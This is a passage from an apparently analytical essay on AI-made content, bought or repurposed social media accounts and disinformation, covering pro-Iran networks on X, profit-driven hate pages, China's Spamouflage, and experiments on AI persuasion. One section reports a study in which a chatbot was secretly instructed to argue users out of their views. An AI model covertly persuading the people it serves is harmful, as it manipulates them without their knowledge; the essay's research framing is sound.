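Bier thought the motive was money. He blamed "broke people" who chase X's creator payments by jumping on any trend, and said that a number of "IDF Girl" accounts, named after the Israeli army, were also run from Pakistan. If people in one country were posing as people on both sides of the war, money is a more likely motive than loyalty to either.

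X can see data that outsiders cannot, such as where people log in, but it has not published the evidence in this case. Bier's explanation also suited the payment rule X had announced the day before. He did not say how many followers the 31 accounts had or how much they had earned. A hacker might have struggled to get 31 accounts to meet X's requirements for payment.

Kanchwala (2026), in *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts*, reports that X cut off the accounts' access to payments, which suggests that at least some of them had it. The article compares the operation to "a classic influence campaign". It also links the network to a supposed journalist in Gaza who had posted a fake video of an attack on Tel Aviv, but ThePrint mentions that person separately, so the link is uncertain.

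The two descriptions are compatible. The operator passed off invented footage as real, which makes it disinformation, and apparently did so to earn money.

### Two pro-Iran networks with a billion views

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks on X whose motive is much less clear. Analysts came across the first accounts in X's recommendation feed, then used repost patterns and account details to find the others. They named the networks BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

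| First month of the war | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views | 772 million | 370 million |
| Accounts that changed username | 80% since the war began | All, in March 2026 |
| Apparent location | West Asia | Mostly South and Southeast Asia |
| Reposts that came from within the network | 82% | 91% |

Many of the new names made the accounts look like news outlets from Iran, Russia, China or India. But the Institute does not report what most of the accounts had posted before or how the operators obtained them, so it is unclear how many were repurposed. The best candidate is "Times of Iran News", a 2021 account that had since changed its name 69 times, or more than once a month. It accounted for about 40% of Verified4War's views.

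The accounts posted false claims and AI-made videos, including footage of American soldiers in Iranian captivity. An AI-made video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv got more than 11 million views despite its AI label. But not all of the accounts' reach came from AI-made content. The most viewed BRICS4CLICKS post named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the most viewed Verified4War post repeated a rumour that the Israeli prime minister had died.

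Existing followers cannot explain most of the views either. BRICS4CLICKS had just under a million followers in total, but its top post got more than 16 million views. Even if every follower saw that post once, about 94% of its views would have come from elsewhere, such as recommendations and reposts. The Institute also thinks the operators probably inflated their popularity artificially.

The Institute found no proof that a state backed either network. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, but a diplomat can share a post without any connection to its author. The Institute could not tell whether the operators wanted money or had political aims.

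Some of the evidence fits both motives. All the Verified4War accounts and nearly two thirds of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had paid subscriptions, which X requires for creator payments but which also provide a blue check mark. Verified4War accounts asked questions such as "do you stand with Iran", an easy way to get replies. BRICS4CLICKS accounts repeated official Iranian claims and posted antisemitic material. That looks more like conviction, but a consistent political line can also be profitable if the audience likes it. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation Witness told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that posts with anti-imperialist themes do well in the global south and on the Western far left (Tuquero, 2026).

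### Accounts that sell goods and political anger

Other accounts are more plainly commercial. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) describes Instagram and TikTok accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that post AI-made videos of teenagers being bullied for selling Christian clothing, with links to buy the clothes. Nobody has identified the operators, and it is unclear whether buyers receive anything. The accounts do not disclose that the bullying is fabricated with AI, so even viewers who buy nothing may get a wrong idea of how people treat Christians.

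Some operators also profit from political anger. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) exposed a network linked to Cambodia that made money from hostility to immigrants and Muslims. The network had more than 500 Facebook pages, 2.8 million followers and 39 websites that posed as American news outlets. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026) describes a similar business in Sri Lanka aimed at the United Kingdom.

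Operators do not need old accounts to make money from political disinformation. Maldita.es' *La red de desinformación política rentable* (2026) found 205 Facebook pages that spread it for income before Spain's general election on 29 November. All of them were created after the election was called. If a new page can earn money within weeks, operators have less reason to buy an old one, at least on Facebook.

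The Philippines has one of the best examples of AI-made content that both attracted an audience and spread political falsehoods. *Soft imagery, alternate realities* (Allauigan, 2026) describes Facebook pages that posted AI-made pictures and videos of the former president Rodrigo Duterte and his family, often depicted as babies. The largest page had 1.1 million followers. Some captions claimed that the AI images showed real tributes that admirers had made from coconut shells or recycled goods. One picture of "shell art" got 290,000 likes two months after Duterte's arrest on an International Criminal Court warrant.

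At least two of the pages earned money from Facebook. Another, Kwentong Bubwit, sold pillows of the babies and advertised a brand of nappies. It now promotes Duterte's daughter Sara for president in 2028. The owners and the Duterte family may both have gained, but Allauigan does not report that the family paid for the posts or that anybody sold the pages.

In the United States, it is less clear who benefits. According to The Decoder, reporters found at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok between January and spring 2026. An AI advertising entrepreneur estimated that each post cost $1 to $3. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes a female "soldier" on Instagram who gained nearly a million followers before the account was suspended. The operators could be political activists, or they could be selling something or planning to sell the accounts. AI clearly helped to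 build these audiences, but there is no record that the accounts were later sold.

### State-linked accounts and the American midterms

Evidence of state-linked repurposing is stronger for China than for Russia or Iran. On 30 October 2026, days before the midterm elections, Graphika's *The #Americans* described an X account about Philippine culture that had more than 200,000 followers. After being dormant from 2022 to 2024, it was now posting divisive material about American politics, and accounts from the Chinese network Spamouflage were promoting it.

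Graphika concluded that Spamouflage operators had probably taken over a genuine account to use its audience, but could not tell how. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that someone may have hacked the account, or its original owner may have sold it. There is no sign that the operators used AI to build the account's following, though Graphika did find that one account used an AI-made video to criticise the democratic process.

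The account posted both for and against Donald Trump and supported the American Communist Party. Accounts that back both sides often look commercial, like the TikTok account that supported both candidates in Chile, but this one shows that a political operation can also back both sides to divide people.

The followers that came with the bought or stolen accounts may not have helped much, since most engagement came from accounts within the network. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that Spamouflage is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and will not affect any real political debate.

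The evidence of repurposing is vaguer for Russia. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* reports that "likely inauthentic or repurposed" accounts spread videos accusing Democratic candidates of corruption and other misconduct. It is unclear from that wording how many of the accounts had a previous identity. Some of the videos put false captions on real footage of celebrities, which doesn't require AI.

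Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, blamed Russia for a campaign against midterm candidates. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia was the most aggressive of the three countries. These statements are useful evidence about who was responsible, but not about where the accounts came from.

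Iran seems to prefer growing its own accounts to buying them. Tuquero describes a network of about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that Linvill's research centre has linked to the Revolutionary Guard. They posed as Latina women from Texas or people from the British Isles, for example, and gained followers by posting about immigration or Scottish independence. After the strikes of 28 February, they switched to defending the Iranian regime.

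In March 2026, Meta removed another Iran-linked operation, which used 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages. The operation's fake personas included an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist.

Some Chinese operators have planned to work in a similar way. OpenAI found that the people behind the comments about data centres had used ChatGPT to edit internal reports on their work. One report proposed using lifestyle and professional content to establish believable, lasting Facebook accounts. This is good evidence that they intended to build audiences with harmless content, but most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no engagement. A network connected to a second Chinese operation used accounts from late 2025 with few or no followers.

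### Does any case document the whole chain?

No public case documents all three steps, in which AI-made content builds an audience, someone sells the account, and the buyer uses it for disinformation. Several come close:

| Case | AI-made content built the audience | Account sold | Disinformation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube facts channel | Yes | Probably | Nobody checked |
| TikTok accounts with invented protests | Yes | Offered for sale | No buyer traced |
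| Duterte pages on Facebook | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, from the same pages |
| Philippine culture account on X | No sign of it | Possibly | Divisive politics, some of it possibly true |
| "Iran War Monitor" accounts | No sign of it | No, hacked | Yes |
| "Oy ve Hilesi" on Twitter | No | Yes | Political attacks |

The facts channel is the closest example of a sold account being used for disinformation, but someone would still have to confirm the sale and find deliberate falsehoods among the later political videos. Cuevas and colleagues call it a sold channel, but they inferred sales from changes of identity. They argue that political news from a channel with no known news organisation behind it is typical of influence operations, whether or not the news is true. That is a reason to investigate the channel, but many ordinary people also run political channels.

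Evidence of a sale is often missing because people also trade accounts through forums, Discord, Telegram and private messages, where deals are very hard to observe. The Spanish sales came to light because a newspaper investigated and a buyer explained himself. Graphika examined an account with 200,000 followers but could not establish whether anyone had sold it. New owners can also delete the old posts, which removes the evidence that AI-made content built the audience.

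As a rough illustration, suppose an account used AI to build its audience, was sold and then spread disinformation. Suppose also that investigators who examine it have a 30% chance of proving the first step, a 20% chance of proving the second and a 50% chance of proving the third. If these chances are independent, investigators would document the whole chain in 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3% of such cases. If they examined 20 such accounts, there would be a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that they documented none completely. If they examined 100, the chance would fall to 5%.

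The percentages are invented, but they suggest that the lack of a complete case is weak evidence against a few dozen such cases among the accounts investigators have examined, and better evidence against hundreds. Neither conclusion covers accounts nobody has examined, and there may be more of these now, at least in the United States. Tuquero reports that the Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies.

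The whole chain also seems uncommon. It needs a sale, and many operators work without one, including those behind the Iranian personas and the new Spanish pages. If bought audiences were common in state-linked networks, they would be easy to notice, because most accounts in those networks have little reach. Two Six Technologies found that the typical inauthentic Russian or Chinese account got one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. In each of three years, an average of only 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers. Some of those may have been bought, but they are too few for buying large audiences to be a main method in the networks the company found.

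The most likely explanation is therefore a mixture. The whole chain has probably happened, since each step has happened separately and the facts channel may well have gone through all of them. But the chain does not appear to supply much of the state-linked disinformation that researchers have found so far. This is less certain for YouTube, where far fewer people have looked.

The Fameswap data would be a good place to search. Of the repurposed channels, 374 had ideological content, and about 11% of them all had AI-made content. If AI use was unrelated to subject, around 42 channels had both. A small team could check the later videos on those 42 channels for false claims and use archived pages to see what the channels had posted before. YouTube could probably help confirm the sales, because it can see when a channel gets a new payment account.

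### What a profit motive changes

A false video made for money can still do harm. Someone who believes that Iran has captured American soldiers is equally wrong whether the video came from a government or from a man hoping for a payment from X. Governments can also benefit from falsehoods they did not pay for, as Iran could when its diplomats shared posts from BRICS4CLICKS.

Fakes can also damage trust in real evidence. After an Iranian embassy posted an AI-made picture of a child's bloody backpack, Alimardani told Tuquero that exposing such images helped people deny the real bombing of a school in Minab. A fake made for profit could have the same effect.

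People who depend on views may even be more effective than people on a government salary, because they earn nothing from posts that nobody watches. Verified4War, whose motive is unknown, averaged about 185,000 views per post. Alimardani co-wrote a study of Iranian influence operations on Twitter from 2008 to 2020, which found that more than 86% of the operations' Arabic tweets got no interactions. A business that relied on engagement would have had to change its methods or close.

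The motive matters more for predicting supply. To the earlier formula, which compared a video's expected income with its cost, a political sponsor adds the amount *s* that it is willing to spend on the video:

*V* × *r* × *p* + *o* + *s* > *c*

Suppose a video costs $1 to make with AI and gets 100 views on a platform that pays $1 per 1,000 views. It earns 10 cents, so a commercial operator with no other income would stop making such videos. A sponsored operator would continue if the sponsor valued each video at more than 90 cents.

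Commercial supply should therefore rise when a subject attracts attention, as it did when Spain called an election and when the war in Iran began. It should also favour audiences that advertisers will pay to reach. This may help explain why people abroad run Facebook pages for Norwegians, who are a small audience but a rich one. Bråthen (2026), in *Utenlandske Facebook-sider sprer innhold om norsk politikk*, found 233 such pages with political content, some of them run from Pakistan. In one Norwegian group, their posts drew nearly 80% of the reactions, and posts about Islam, immigration and integration did best on average. The content was not necessarily false, but the same pages could spread falsehoods if doing so earned more money.

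The supply of sponsored disinformation should depend less on attention or platform payments. Spamouflage has continued for years with few real readers, and a stricter payment rule on X would give the campaign's operators no reason to stop.

Some operators fit neither group. OpenAI thinks the people behind the data centre comments probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The company presumably wanted a profit, but its income came from contracts, so its clients' budgets are the best guide to how much it will post next year.

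## Whether more supply means more exposure and more belief

The number of posts a campaign like Spamouflage publishes is a poor measure of the campaign's effect. A post changes what people do only if they see it, believe it and act on that belief. People debating AI and disinformation often infer the effect on an election directly from the number of posts.

Suppose an operator publishes 1,000 posts that get 500 views each. One view in 1,000 changes the viewer's mind, and one in 50 of those people then votes differently. The 500,000 views would change 500 minds and ten votes. AI might let the operator publish twice as many posts, but that would change 20 votes only if the average post still got as many views and was equally convincing. The figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on steps that cheaper production does not directly affect.

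Most studies measure only one or two of these steps. The DC Weekly researchers counted articles and surveyed people about a few of them, while the older American consumption studies estimated what people saw. Most persuasion experiments measure belief among people who agreed to read or watch something for a survey. Few measure donations, votes or other behaviour.

### What people see without looking for it

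Facebook has the best public figures on how often a feed shows people "unconnected" posts, which come from outside their friends, the pages they follow and the groups they have joined. DiResta and Goldstein reported that these posts made up 8% of views in American feeds in the second quarter of 2021 and 24% in the third quarter of 2023. The share was 39.0% in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The figures exclude advertisements, and Meta warns that changes in its methods can make comparisons over time imperfect, but the share has clearly risen.

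This weakens the claim that people must want misinformation to come across it. However, the software's recommendations depend partly on what people have done before, so the recommendations can also reflect demand. DiResta and Goldstein saw more AI-generated images in their own feeds after clicking on some for their research. But two of their colleagues had seen such images before they began investigating. A click can also come from brief curiosity, which is much weaker than the desire for misinformation that the demand view describes.

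The same figures weaken the case for buying followers. In the second quarter of 2026, posts from pages and other public accounts that people followed made up 14.8% of views, less than half the share of unconnected posts. If all unconnected posts came from such accounts, about 71% of the accounts' views would come from people who didn't follow them. The true share is lower because some unconnected posts come from other sources, such as groups. Still, an operator can reach many strangers without buying an audience, as the pro-Iran networks on X did.

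Reach can also fall quickly. A page called "Things You Don't Know" had 131.9 million viewers in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other page, including Fox News. In the next quarter it fell out of the top 20. The page in 20th place had 81.6 million viewers, so "Things You Don't Know" must have lost at least 38% of its viewers. Nothing suggests that this page misled anyone or changed hands, but someone who buys a page after a good quarter cannot assume that the software will keep recommending it.

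Meta counts a view when a post covers at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, and applies the same rule to videos. A post's million views may therefore include many from people who scrolled past without reading it.

Older methods of measuring exposure, which looked for links to known fake news sites, would now miss almost everything people see in their Facebook feeds. Only 1.1% of feed views in the second quarter of 2026 were of posts with a link to an outside website.

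### Belief after reading AI-written propaganda

It is easier to test whether people believe AI-written propaganda once they read it. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three more on each topic. One of the original articles claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

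Each person first rated the main claims of four topics without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two and rated those claims. These were the shares who agreed:

| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
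| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |

The original articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's raised it by 19.1. An operator who used GPT-3 without checking the output would therefore need about 20% more readers to persuade the same number of people (23/19.1 ≈ 1.2). That is a small disadvantage if AI makes the articles much cheaper. After a person discarded the two of 18 articles that did not make the intended point, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

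The researchers also report 52.7% agreement when they edited the prompts and counted only the best of the three articles on each topic, which is higher than for the original propaganda. This figure is probably too high, because they picked the best articles using the survey results themselves. Some of those articles may have scored highest by luck, and a propagandist would have to choose without those results.

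The experiment is good evidence that even a primitive model could write persuasive propaganda, and later models are probably at least as good. But the participants had passed attention checks and answered immediately after reading, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would read such an article in a feed or how long they would believe it.

### Repeating a claim in different words

The experiment by Dash and colleagues resembled social media more closely, since participants saw several posts making the same claim. Neither copied nor AI-paraphrased posts had a significant overall effect on belief. The paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim participants had seen by an estimated 0.13 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.29.

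The posts about a stolen election and a planned pandemic covered famous claims that most participants already rejected. After the paraphrased posts, belief rose more among Republicans, who believed the claims more to begin with, than among Democrats. This fits the demand view, because the posts worked better on people already inclined to agree. However, the comparison was unplanned and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

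The paraphrased posts also gave a stronger impression of wide agreement to people who knew less about the subject. This was another unplanned comparison, but it suggests that repetition may work better for unfamiliar claims, an effect that a study of famous conspiracy theories would largely miss.

People who saw copied posts were less willing to share the campaign's messages than the control group, while those who saw paraphrased posts did not differ significantly from it. AI may therefore help a campaign avoid annoying people, even where it does not increase their belief.

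### Newer models and ordinary use

Newer models are very persuasive when people agree to talk to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from 2025. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, while the researchers estimated a human advertisement's effect at 5.9 points from an earlier study's data.

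The chatbots may have had a larger effect than the video partly because they presented more argument. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words and could answer objections, while the video lasted no more than a minute. Repurposed accounts mostly publish posts and videos, so they probably have less effect than the chatbots did.

The largest test of AI persuasion in everyday use found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After participants had four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version and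 then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Hidden persuasion changed support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

The hidden persuasion had less effect than the open conversation because many people never received it and because the message itself was weaker. The secret instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by only 51 percentage points. If people who received no such argument were unaffected, the effect on those who received one because of the instruction was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is roughly double the overall effect, but still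 only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A repurposed account would have less trouble delivering its message, because its operator can post about politics at any time. But a post that someone sees between unrelated videos is more like a passing remark than a long conversation. I expect its effect would be closer to 0.07 than to 0.36, although nobody has tested this directly.

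Persuasion can last for weeks. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

People who received the hidden persuasion were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. An account that changes subject abruptly may put people off in the same way.

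### AI-made posts in real feeds

Researchers do not appear to have published a field experiment that randomly added false AI-made posts to people's real feeds and measured what those people came to believe. Several studies cover part of the question.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that, in a 680-person experiment by Møller and colleagues, several AI tools for social media increased output and engagement but made the content seem less authentic and of lower quality. More engagement therefore does not mean more trust. The paper also cites research in which labels on AI-made content made unlabelled content nearby seem more authentic. This could help operators who leave AI-made posts unlabelled, as many on TikTok do.

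*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared false text, AI-generated images and real videos taken out of context in an experiment with 982 Americans. Visual disinformation was not consistently more convincing than text. The exception was misleading use of real video about the war in Ukraine, which does not require AI.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to an AI-generated recording in which the head of the Sudanese army seemed to order attacks on civilians. An Israeli news presenter shared the recording in March 2024. Most commenters distrusted the post, mainly because it conflicted with their politics, and only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Some people believed the recording but rejected the presenter's account of it. Commenters are probably more political than people who watch silently, so the study is weak evidence about the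 wider audience.

The experiment by Chmel and colleagues, which ran for months in real feeds, is the best evidence on behaviour, though its creators were real people. Participants paid to follow progressive creators gave around 10 percentage points more to liberal causes, relative to conservative ones. Those who followed mainly political creators were also several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Neither kind of creator had a significant effect on turnout or protest.

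### Whether new falsehoods replace old ones

More views of a new false video do not necessarily mean more exposure to false content overall. Suppose the video gets 100 views and people spend no extra time online, so that each view replaces a view of something else. If a share *d* of the replaced posts were also false, total exposure to falsehoods rises by:

100 × (1 − *d*)

Without the new video, someone who watches a lot of election conspiracy videos might have watched another one. If *d* is 0.8 for such viewers, 100 views of the new video add only 20 false views. Followers of a facts channel would more likely have watched something harmless, so if *d* is 0.05 for them, 100 views add 95. Replacement is therefore a good reason to worry less about people who already seek out misinformation, but not about people who followed an account for trivia.

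None of the experiments described here measured *d*, but Chmel and colleagues measured whether new content replaced other social media use. Participants who took the paid quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each assigned creator, and spent about 10% more time on social media than the control group. The political mix of the rest of their viewing did not change significantly. This suggests new videos partly add to what people watch, though unpaid people might have made less time for them.

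Participants paid to follow creators who avoided politics became more conservative. The researchers think this most likely happened because the participants, a fairly liberal group, spent more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. If they are right, harmless AI-made videos could increase exposure to disinformation by keeping people online longer. Someone who views 10% more posts from the same mix will see 10% more false ones, even if nobody sells or repurposes an account.

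### Whether a flood lowers trust in accurate news

False posts can also do harm by making people doubt true ones. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,735 Americans that varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83%. People who saw a higher share trusted the news less. Even the lowest share is well above the 1% to 5% that Acerbi and colleagues estimated for the news people actually see, so the experiments are better evidence about a large increase in false news than about present conditions.

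People already seem more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

On the figures in a simulation by Acerbi and colleagues, who belong to the demand camp, doubling the number of false items would do no more harm than a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in people's acceptance of reliable news. A flood of false items that persuades hardly anyone could therefore still do as much harm by lowering trust in reliable news.

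AI-made content may cause doubt even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group AI videos that were clearly labelled, then videos made by people. This group doubted the later videos more than a control group did. The study had only 100 participants and needs repeating, but it suggests that labels may not prevent this kind of harm.

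Doubt also affects how people judge news outlets. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. The choice of image made little difference to average demand for the outlet's newsletter. But many people thought the real photograph was AI-made, and demand was about ten percentage points lower among those who believed this. This may be partly because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect its pictures.

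Lower trust does not always drive people away from good sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment run in early 2025 with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. About 17,000 readers took a quiz. Half tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got only 28% of the answers right, while the rest answered questions about current affairs. The AI quiz slightly lowered trust in all the outlets and platforms surveyed (by about 0.05 standard deviations overall). But it also raised visits to the newspaper's pages by 2.5% over the next three days and reduced subscription cancellations by about a third over five months.

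The researchers argue that a reliable newspaper becomes more valuable when everything else gets harder to trust. This gives some support to the demand camp, since Simon and Altay also expect people to turn to mainstream media. But 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and the extra visits came mostly from heavy readers. People who get their news from a feed may have no trusted newspaper to return to. The experiment also taught participants about fakes instead of exposing them to many false stories.

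### Followers who came for something else

Chefs on Instagram are a useful comparison for repurposed accounts. *Unexpected Voices* (2026) analysed millions of posts and comments from before and after the Israel–Hamas war began. Some chefs with a personal connection to the conflict added political comments to their posts about food. Engagement rose overall, but loyal followers, including those who shared the chef's politics, withdrew more as the posts became more political.

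A repurposed account changes far more than these chefs did, so its followers have even less reason to stay interested, although some may not notice the change.

The behavior of the chefs' followers seems to contradict the finding by Chmel and colleagues that mostly apolitical creators are especially persuasive. Payment may explain the difference, because the paid quizzes gave participants a reason to keep watching, while the chefs' followers could scroll past. The subject may matter too, since a war divides people more than the occasional video about public health. Together the studies suggest that people can be open to politics from an account they followed for something else, but that many will not watch much of it.

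The demand argument therefore applies only partly to these people. It doesn't explain their first exposure, because they can see a false post without wanting misinformation. It explains what happens next much better, since followers who dislike the new subject can ignore it or leave. Whether they believe the posts they do watch probably depends on the subject. Opinions on a famous conspiracy theory are hard to change, but followers may readily accept a claim about a foreign politician they don't know.

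### An experiment with a repurposed channel

In *How Social Media Influencers Shape the Politics of Young Adults*, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2024) registered a plan to examine how "going political" affects a creator's later engagement. The results would show whether an audience stays, but not what it comes to believe.

A fuller test could use a research app with a realistic feed. Volunteers would agree to see posts on various subjects, some of them possibly misleading, and most would follow an AI-made channel of entertaining facts for eight weeks. The researchers would then randomly divide them into groups:

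| Group | What people see next |
|---|---|
| Unchanged channel | More entertaining facts |
| Occasional politics | The same channel with one political video a week |
| Repurposed channel | A new name and only political videos |
| Strangers | The same political videos as recommendations, from a channel they never followed |

Comparing how much the repurposed channel's followers and the strangers watched would show how much, if at all, buying followers increases exposure. Comparing beliefs in the repurposed and unchanged groups would show whether the videos persuaded anyone. The app could also record which posts people skipped or replaced, to measure *d*. A later survey could test whether the effect lasted and whether trust in accurate news had fallen. To limit harm, the researchers could use minor falsehoods about obscure subjects and correct them at the end.

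If the demand view is right, followers of the repurposed channel should soon stop watching, and their beliefs should hardly change. If AI-built audiences are valuable for disinformation, those followers should watch much more than the strangers do, and some should come to believe the claims.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group (15.7/0.1²). An effect of 0.034, like that of the hidden chatbot persuasion, would need about 13,600. Velez and colleagues got much more precise estimates than a simple comparison would have, partly by adjusting for people's earlier opinions. With the same precision, about 2,800 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.034.
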